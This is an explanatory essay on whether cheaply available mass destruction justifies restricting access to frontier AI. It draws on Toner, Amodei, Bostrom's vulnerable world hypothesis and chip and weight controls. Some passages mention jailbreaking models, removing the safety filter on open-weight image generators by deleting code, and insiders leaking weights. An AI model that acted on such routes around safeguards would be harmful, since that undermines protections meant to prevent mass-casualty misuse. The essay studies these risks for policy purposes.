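# Restricting Access to Advanced AI When Destruction Becomes Cheap

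## The argument that cheap destruction requires restricted access to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can write software, find flaws in computer systems and help with laboratory science. These abilities are also useful to people who want to do harm. People who work on AI policy have long worried that models will reduce the skill, money and time needed to cause mass casualties or cripple essential systems such as the power grid. Small groups, and perhaps individuals, would then have destructive capabilities that today belong mostly to states.

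One response is to restrict who can use frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. But nearly everyone who uses these models means no harm, and defenders need many of the same tools as attackers. Restrictions would also leave a powerful capability in the hands of whoever still has access. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether it justifies these drawbacks.

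### The argument in five steps

A clear short version of the case for restriction comes from an opponent of its conclusion, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Condensed, it runs as follows:

1. AI is growing more capable, in programming and scientific research among other fields.
2. At some point those capabilities could make it much easier for malicious people to carry out enormously harmful attacks, for example on critical infrastructure or with new biological weapons.
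3. The world contains enough such people, terrorist groups included, that some of them will try.
4. Society has no reliable way of stopping them at present, and one successful attack could kill thousands or millions.
5. The only way to manage the danger is therefore strict nonproliferation, which means keeping the dangerous capability from spreading to anyone who might misuse it.

Toner thinks the first four steps are basically right. She rejects the conclusion because she expects a strict regime to fail and to damage freedom. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to build defences against it.

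Her position is consistent because the argument has a gap. Its premise about society's defences is that nobody can reliably stop such attacks now, but its conclusion covers the indefinite future. To reach that conclusion, a supporter of restriction also has to show that better defences will not arrive in time, that the restriction will hold, and that the harm it prevents outweighs the good uses it blocks. None of these claims follows from the first four steps, and most of the serious disagreement is about them.

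Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, reach a more conditional conclusion than the one Toner attacks. They think restrictions on AI capabilities make sense when the potential harm is high, other measures do too little, and the restrictions can be targeted. They also point out that an attacker usually needs more than a model. A toxin design hurts nobody until someone makes the substance and spreads it, and the export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus largely on access to materials and much less on information. So restricting access to AI is only one of several ways a government that accepts the danger can act.

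Showing that a restriction would fail does not fully answer the argument either. If the first four steps are true, the danger remains and somebody has to propose another way to address it. Toner complains that many advocates of open-source AI stop at the conclusion that control would be draconian and would not work.

### Expertise and motive

The argument relies on the fact that, in the past, few people could kill on a massive scale, and those few very rarely wanted to.

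Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early and influential account of how this might change. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and closely protected information, while chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He thought self-replication increased the danger because an organism can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once.

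Joy did not trust defensive shields, because he thought that nobody could build them in time and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The remaining remedy was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because the new technologies did not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. Checking that people had given them up would therefore require inspection on an unprecedented scale, and many would resist the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

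A quarter of a century later, knowledge is still an obstacle. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes up Joy's worry in an essay of January 2026. Molecular biology has lowered the barrier to biological weapons, writes Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but making one still takes an enormous amount of expertise, including practical know-how that a search engine will not supply. His fear is that AI will supply it. A model could guide a person of average ability through a long and error-prone process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a computer fault. (Amodei sells access to such models, and so has a commercial interest in how governments treat them.)

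He adds that mass destruction requires both the ability and the wish to cause it, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone with the training to start a plague has probably spent years in education and has a promising career, a disciplined character, and a great deal to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such cases are famous partly because they are so unusual. An AI model that gives an expert's ability to anyone who asks would break the correlation, because people could gain the ability without first being filtered by long training.

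The expected number of attempts at mass destruction in a year is the number of people able to make one multiplied by the fraction of them who would. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people have the ability and one in ten million of them would use it in a given year. That gives 0.001 expected attempts a year, or one in a thousand years. If 100 million people have the ability and the fraction stays the same, the expected number rises to ten a year, and if the larger group is also ten times as willing, it rises to a hundred. Nobody knows the true values, and many attempts would fail, but a change in who has the ability could have a much larger effect than any likely change in how many people are violent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term type-1 vulnerability for the extreme case, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few willing individuals or small groups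 would probably devastate civilisation.

Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is evidence against the claim about motive. Amodei replies that this is to be expected while attacks are difficult, since only able people succeed at them. He predicts that if attacks became easy, less able people would begin to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that require little skill, such as school shootings. This reply reconciles the claim with the evidence but does not establish the correlation, because nobody can count the people who would have attempted mass murder but lacked the training.

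Amodei thinks the best objection is that these newcomers may not want to carry out a biological attack. Disturbed people are unpredictable, and such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and takes months of patience. He accepts that society may be lucky in this way, but he thinks this is weak protection, because motives change without warning and ideologically driven groups, such as the hijackers of September 2001, have shown plenty of patience. He also notes that mass murderers copy one another's methods, and that no change in technology explains why serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later. This history supports both the objection and his reply, since an available method can stay unpopular for decades but can also catch on quickly.

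Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen immediately after it becomes widely possible. But he worries about the risk accumulating across millions of people over several years, and about how many people a successful attack would kill.

### Kinds of restriction

"Restricting access to AI" can mean several different things, and they differ a great deal in what they cost and whom they stop.

The most basic way to restrict access to a model is to control its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and train it further. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The freedom to modify them has benefits, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of speakers of minority languages who adapt a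 model to work better in their own. But publication is close to irreversible. A developer who later discovers a danger can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it or delete the old one. To restrict access, a developer must therefore keep the weights unpublished and protect them from theft.

A company can keep a model's weights private and still let the public use the model. Users send requests to the company's servers, which run the model and return only its answers. Researchers call this structured access. It lets the company refuse requests, keep records, and close the account of anyone who seems to be planning harm.

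A company can let people use a model while blocking particular capabilities, usually through safeguards, which are measures that make the model less likely to help with harmful tasks. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Amodei concedes that people can jailbreak any model, meaning that they can find wording that gets past its training. Anthropic therefore runs a second system that looks for material related to biological weapons and blocks it. This system accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Safeguards are much weaker on open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a few lines of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global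 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists, among its research problems, how to make a model reliably "unlearn" a dangerous capability before release.

Blocking a capability for everyone also takes it from people with good reasons to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model which refuses all questions about cyberattacks can hamper the people who defend against them. Some developers therefore reserve certain products for people or organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic went further on 7 April 2026, when it restricted public access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026).

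Governments can also restrict access to the computing power that AI requires. The United States announced controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a government could require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check their customers. Toner thinks chip controls can plausibly limit how many organisations build the vast computing clusters that train frontier models, but are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement.

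The most drastic restrictions are on development. A company can decide not to train a model with a certain capability, researchers can withhold a discovery, and in an extreme case a government could put a secrecy order on a patent. Joy's relinquishment is a restriction of this kind. Amodei rejects it and considers even substantially slowing AI untenable, because he expects rival companies and authoritarian states to continue.

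Anderljung and Hazell call the general difficulty the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, they explain that measures tend to be blunter the more directly they affect the underlying capability. A rule against producing any text about violence would stop some threats, but it would also stop a student from getting help with a war novel. They prefer narrower measures where those are enough, such as catching harmful material before it spreads or punishing the person responsible.

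### Misuse and loss of control

The argument concerns harm that people do with AI. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Loss of control is a separate danger, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Amodei also distinguishes misuse from loss of control. When he discusses terrorist attacks, he assumes that the models follow instructions and asks what the wrong people would tell them to do.

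The distinction matters for policy because a remedy for one danger may do nothing for the other. Checking customers' identities can keep a model from terrorists, but it offers no protection if the model itself behaves dangerously when used by a respectable customer or inside the company that built it. Toner limits her case against nonproliferation to misuse because, she writes, societies have long experience of adapting to new tools in bad hands but none of handling machines more capable than people. She suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation worry at least as much about AI taking control, and talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Readers have to judge the argument about cheap destruction on misuse alone.

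Misuse can mean destroying things or seizing power. Amodei worries about small actors doing the first and large actors doing the second. An actor must become stronger than everybody else to seize power, so that threat comes from those who are already strong. Destruction takes little strength where attack is much easier than defence, so the threat there comes from the most numerous group. A policy that keeps AI from most people can therefore reduce the risk of destruction while increasing the risk that someone seizes power.

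### Four answers and three questions of fact

People who take the danger seriously have given four main answers.

- **Indefinite denial:** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would combine controls on chips, protection of weights and safeguards on models to keep catastrophic capabilities from rogue actors.
- **Temporary delay:** Toner would slow the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time, and use that time to prepare for its arrival.
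- **Wide access with resilience:** the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, would put the effort into society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers have.
- **A single controller:** one authority would hold the most dangerous capabilities on everyone's behalf, an idea with a precedent in the proposals of 1946 to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency.

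Supporters and opponents of restricted access disagree on three factual questions. The first is how easy AI makes mass destruction, given the materials, equipment and practical skill an attacker still needs. The second is how well defenders can protect a society when they have AI too. The third is how long a restriction can keep a capability from people who want it, given that the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly.

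If mass destruction stays hard even with a model's help, the argument fails at its second step. If it becomes easy and defenders can keep up, wide access looks better than restriction, since the defenders need the tools. If they cannot keep up, much depends on how long a restriction lasts. One that lasts for decades would make it realistic to deny access indefinitely, while the value of one that lasts a year or two depends entirely on what people do in that time. The hardest case is one where destruction is easy, defences are weak and restrictions soon fail, and this is also where the pressure to put a single controller in charge is strongest. The answer may also differ between fields. Amodei has some hope that defenders can keep pace in computer security, but much less that they can in biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself and every countermeasure needs people to organise it.

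## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The worry that technology could make destruction easy does not depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked whether some possible technology would devastate any civilisation that discovered it under present political conditions. Most of his examples come from nuclear weapons and biology, and he mentions AI only in passing. But the case for restricting AI relies on the same reasoning, and his arithmetic is directly relevant to how strict a restriction would have to be.

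### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to particularly careful or wise technology policy.

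Bostrom illustrates the point with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is hard and costly. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group or other non-state organisation has ever had one. He asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

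In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the knowledge. If he convinces the United States government to ban nuclear physics, the government has to close university departments without saying why. The dismissed physicists speculate about the reason until some work it out, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but glass and metal are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people flee the others, and the authorities enforce a ban on glass and batteries with informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse entirely.

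### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Put more exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The present world is in that condition, which has three features:

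1. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. No reliable mechanism gets states to solve global problems together, particularly when vital security interests are involved.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These few are the apocalyptic residual.

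To count as devastation in Bostrom's sense, an event must do at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of all people, or as cutting global GDP by more than half for over ten years. Today that would mean about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression is thought to have cut world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy had largely recovered a few years later. Bostrom still set the threshold well below human extinction, because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government. He thinks a catastrophe that most people survived could be.

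An attack that killed a million people would fall short of this threshold by a factor of more than a thousand. Someone can therefore reject the hypothesis and still want to restrict AI, because the argument Toner condensed concerns attacks that kill thousands or millions.

The hypothesis describes what happens if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists, so it does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can also close. The "easy nukes" vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method and closes when people can affordably prevent nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no protection is possible and the technology is never lost, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Temporary restrictions make most sense for a vulnerability that will close.

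### Four types of vulnerability

In a type-1 vulnerability, destruction has become so easy that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation if the semi-anarchic condition persists. "Easy nukes" is the standard example.

In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom calls his example "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s, each Cold War superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have survived relatively unharmed. Each side's fear of the other could then have started a war that neither wanted.

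In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving, heating and farming could raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. No single person could cause the disaster, and people could contribute to it with ordinary motives.

Type-0 covers accidental devastation, where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead because they misjudged the risk. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that they were lucky to make their mistake in the second calculation and not the first.

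Keeping a capability from the general public mainly addresses type 1. It does little about type 2a, because the states and large organisations that pose the danger would keep their access. Bostrom gives an AI example of type 2a in a footnote: in a race to build machine superintelligence, the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

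### Ease and destructiveness

Whether a technology creates a type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If a single attack does more damage, the technology can create this vulnerability even when the attack is harder to carry out.

Bostrom shows this with two cases that differ only in the weapon produced. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite be a civilisational vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-resourced terrorist organisation would be much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team could produce, in the same time, a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. This is a type-1 vulnerability, and he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years,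 because only one group would have to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

A technology can devastate civilisation even if no single user could do so alone. A person who can build one city-destroying bomb would still struggle to build hundreds and deliver them undetected. But if the bomb is easy enough to make, hundreds of people will each destroy a city, and they do not need to know of one another.

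The number of people an AI model helps is therefore an incomplete measure of how dangerous it is. A model that helps only small, fairly skilled teams could be more dangerous than one that helps everybody, if those teams are working on something that spreads by itself.

### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction. The motive might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million has such a motive and would not be deterred by any punishment. This is his judgement, not based on a survey or count, but he points out that criminal hackers already act from several of the same motives.

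The table multiplies his one-in-a-million figure by different numbers of people able to attack to get the expected number of attackers. The calculations are illustrative and do not come from his paper. The last column shows how many people each attack would have to kill for the total to reach 1.2 billion.

| People able to act | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one attacker | Deaths per attack needed for devastation |
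|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% | 1.2 billion, if anyone attacks |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1.2 billion |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 120 million |
| 100 million | 100 | effectively certain | 12 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | effectively certain | 1.2 million |

If 100,000 people were able to carry out such an attack, most likely none of them would, but among a billion there would be about a thousand attackers. Together they could devastate civilisation if each killed about as many people as live in a large city.

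Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of willing people would reduce the danger less than proportionally. He estimates that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, would remove perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities. The reduction would be small because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, or how many attackers it would therefore take to devastate civilisation. Given a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. He spreads his uncertainty evenly over factors of ten, which is called a log-uniform distribution.

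He does not show the calculation, but a simple version reproduces his figures. Suppose that 1,000 people are willing and able to attack, and that devastation takes somewhere between one and 1,000 attackers, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving that number to 500 prevents devastation only if it takes more than 500 attackers. The range from 500 to 1,000 spans about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), and the whole range from one to 1,000 spans three. Halving therefore removes 0.3 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent, of the risk. With a million willing and able people and a range from one to a million, it removes 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent.

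The same method gives the effect of larger cuts:

| Cut in the number of willing and able people | Risk removed if the range is three orders of magnitude | Risk removed if it is six |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 99.9% | over 90% | 50% |

(A cut of 99.9 per cent does not remove all of the risk in the narrower case, because it leaves one expected attacker, and one may be enough.)

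Bostrom makes this point about changing people's motives, but it applies equally to access, since halving the number of people able to attack reduces the number both able and willing as much as halving the share who are willing. Raising the price of a dangerous AI capability so that half its users gave it up would achieve very little. An identity check that stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers would remove between a sixth and a third of the risk. Access has to be cut by roughly four orders of magnitude to help much, as in moving from a billion users to 100,000 vetted ones. Motives are very hard to change on that scale, but restricting access could achieve a cut that large.

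In practice a restriction would probably achieve less than the table shows. Somebody planning an attack will try harder to get round it than somebody who is merely curious, so a rule that excludes 99.99 per cent of the public may exclude a much smaller share of those who would do harm. The calculation also assumes very wide uncertainty about how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. If evidence narrowed the range for the number needed to the one order of magnitude just below the actual number of attackers, halving the actual number would remove 30 per cent of the risk.

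A published model of the same product adds the dimension of time. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, multiplies the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, E, by the chance P that each of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is approximately 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. To estimate E, he counted the authors of scientific articles on genetic techniques and found about 180,000 who had published five or more in eight years. If each had a one in ten million chance of acting in a given year, the formula would give a median of 39 years. At one in a billion it would give 3,900. (These two values of P are only examples.)

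The model assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the first one ends civilisation. It uses the number of authors as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit a genetic technique that nobody has yet described. The results therefore show how sensitive survival is to the two numbers, but they are poor forecasts. Sotos also notes that E depends on the balance between attack and defence, so better defences would lower E.

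In this model, halving either E or P doubles the median survival time. This is consistent with the claim that halving the residual achieves little, because Bostrom's calculation concerns whether devastation happens at all once a vulnerability has opened, while Sotos's concerns how soon it happens. A restriction that prevents few disasters in the end might still postpone them for years, and those years are valuable if people use them to build defences.

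### Four routes to stabilisation

Bostrom lists four ways to prevent a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks that only policing and governance on an unprecedented scale, including constant surveillance, would give civilisation a general ability to protect itself. He does not claim that these measures would be desirable overall.

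Bostrom considers it unrealistic to halt technology in general, because that would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He is more favourable to restraining particular technologies. For example, cheaper ways to enrich uranium would make nuclear weapons easier to build, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would compensate.

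Differential technological development is the general principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order matters. Ideally, protection arrives before the danger, or else soon after it. If a technology creates a significant risk every month until defences are ready, delaying it by even one month is worthwhile. Bostrom's examples of protective work include monitoring disease outbreaks, filtering air and detecting secret weapons programmes. The principle does not solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage over protection once all the relevant technology is mature.

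In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) argues that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, and wonders about some form of "AI danger tax", but considers the problem of aligning markets with differential development unsolved. This is a serious gap in any plan to delay a dangerous AI capability while defences improve, because a delay does not by itself lead anyone to build those defences.

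Given the arithmetic above, changing motives across a whole population looks hopeless. Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when it may require special equipment and only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening those specialists carefully could then make a real difference and allow time for other measures. Trusted access to AI, in which developers give vetted users capabilities that they block for everyone else, similarly works best while few people can get those capabilities another way.

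Bostrom considers secrecy a stopgap. It may be impossible to keep dangerous information from spreading, and other people can rediscover it. When many people can each decide whether to publish something, it becomes almost certain that at least one of them will, even if publishing is very unwise. Some scientists tried to keep research on avian flu out of print, and the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. But Bostrom adds that a fully successful attempt to suppress a discovery might never appear in the public record. The known cases may therefore make secrecy look less effective than it is.

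Controlling materials works well when an attack requires something rare, as nuclear weapons do, but fails when the ingredients are already widely available or too much of the economy needs them. Threats of punishment don't deter the apocalyptic residual, who by definition would act even if they were certain to be caught.

For biology, Bostrom recommends several partial measures, including background checks on laboratory staff and limits on who can buy the most advanced instruments. He would also have people order synthetic DNA from a small number of closely monitored providers instead of buying their own synthesis machines. Legitimate researchers could still get the DNA they need, and the providers could see who was ordering what.

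An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has a similar arrangement with its users. In both cases, the provider has control only as long as people cannot get their own machine or, for AI, a copy of the weights. Bostrom thinks it would be prudent to start with partial measures such as these, but he warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last. For example, countries do not coordinate their existing laboratory controls, so a bad actor can look for the laxest rules. These controls also focus on biological samples, although information is increasingly the main concern.

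### Is the hypothesis true?

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He and Matthew van der Merwe took the same position two years later in their Aeon essay *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*.

Some of the best evidence against the hypothesis comes from history. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the lethality of weapons across history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Weapons became deadlier extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier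 weapons needed large support teams.

The trend looks far more alarming when measured by the destructive power of the world's explosives, which increased ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But nearly all of that increase came from nuclear weapons, which belong to states, so the two findings are compatible. Technology has increased the destructive power of large organisations much more than that of individuals. That is some reason to doubt that the next invention will be a black ball. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the need for support teams has kept heavy weapons out of individuals' hands, and AI might replace those teams.

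Sceptics also argue that if an easy route to ruin existed, somebody or something would already have stumbled on it. Nielsen answers that dangerous new weapons rarely arise by chance. They come from searches guided by a better understanding of nature, and such searches can find possibilities that billions of years of random events would not produce. He also warns against trusting intuition. The American admiral William Leahy, for example, had long experience of weapons but said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

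Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but has doubts about what kind of claim it is. It covers every technology people might ever invent, and nobody can explore more than a tiny fraction of them. Even if someone invented a cheap device that wiped out humanity, that would not show the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which such destructive capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if the world remains semi-anarchic. He thinks many people who work on technology assume this without argument. Evidence can make either view more or less plausible, but no experiment will settle which is right.

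Decisions about AI depend on whether AI will soon let many more people cause mass casualties, not on whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Researchers can at least partly investigate this narrower question by testing models and studying past attacks.

A further objection to the urn image is that it suggests each technology has a fixed colour. Nielsen argues that a technology's danger depends on everything around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building regulations. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Bostrom can accept this, since he says that vulnerabilities close when protection becomes affordable. But it means that policy partly determines the number of able attackers, because somebody who can make a weapon that no longer works against a prepared society should not count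 as able.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look random. Technologies develop in steps from earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map possible technologies, identify the dangerous regions in advance and steer away from them. The map would not need to be complete, just as a good mechanic can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. Bostrom partly anticipates this in his discussion of differential development, where he imagines balls whose textures give clues to their colour. Ćirković argues that the burden of proof falls on those who call the mapping impossible. The larger difficulty is that a map of the most dangerous technologies would also help attackers, so it might have to stay secret. Bostrom observes that risk assessment can itself create hazardous information.

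Ćirković's other objection is that membership of the apocalyptic residual changes with social conditions. He argues that totalitarian rule produces many of the people who come to hate humanity, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If so, heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it was meant to contain by radicalising more people. Ćirković supports this with a fictional case and the scholarly literature on totalitarianism, but he does not estimate how large the effect would be. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the residual would make little difference, while a hundredfold increase could cancel much of the benefit of a strict restriction.

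## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities out of general use indefinitely

Cutting the number of capable attackers by several orders of magnitude requires a strict restriction. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, contains one of the most detailed plans for one. They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as governments do with fissile material. No government plans to let terrorists have enriched uranium once everyone has had time to prepare, and the analogy implies that some AI capabilities should also be withheld indefinitely.

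The plan relies on deterrence to restrain rival great powers. Deterrence works by influencing an opponent's intentions, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think rogue actors are too unpredictable for that, so governments have to limit what they are able to do. They argue that export controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare, and that hostile states have cooperated on such controls out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. They hope the United States and China will cooperate in a similar way to control AI chips.

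A restriction that lasts too long prevents some good uses, but a government can still lift it, whereas a developer cannot take back model weights published too early. This difference favours keeping the restriction for as long as nobody knows whether defences would hold. The argument assumes that governments would lift a restriction they no longer needed, which critics doubt.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

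Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three measures, the first of which is control of advanced AI chips. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them, unlike algorithms or data.

Under their plan, anyone who sells high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any intended transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, and satellite images would reveal undeclared data centres. Firmware, the built-in software closest to the hardware, would provide a further check. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That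 is precise enough to tell whether it is in the right country, and the chip could shut down if it had been smuggled. Manufacturers could also make chips that need regular authorisation to keep working, or that connect only to other chips on an approved list.

These measures would make it hard for a terrorist group to train a frontier model or run one at scale. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the firmware to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, but they do not expect it to be perfectly secure.

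Chip controls achieve much less when the dangerous model is small. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, discuss the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open model people can run on local hardware. No company then sees the requests, so nobody can detect misuse or enforce a refusal. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that existing governance relies on a "Big Compute" paradigm, which may fail as smaller, decentralised models spread. Although capability correlates with computing power, the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore describes limits on computing power as a way to "buy time".

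The second lever is information security, which protects the weights of the most capable models and the research ideas behind them. Companies would give access to the weights only to staff who need it. Governments would let companies vet employees more thoroughly than the law now allows, and would share intelligence about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about insiders as well as hackers. An employee might publish a model because they believe information should be free, or face pressure from officials while visiting an adversarial country.

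Some proponents of indefinite restriction want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. These proponents can accept this gap because they think public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state. The rival would keep a stolen model to itself, at least at first, whereas terrorists can download published weights. They therefore suggest an international agreement against publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

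The second lever depends on that agreement. Perfect security at every American laboratory would achieve little if a company elsewhere published an equally capable model. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht observes that the leading open models are also the leading Chinese ones. Theft by a state also carries risk, because that state may later publish the weights, pass them to an ally or lose them.

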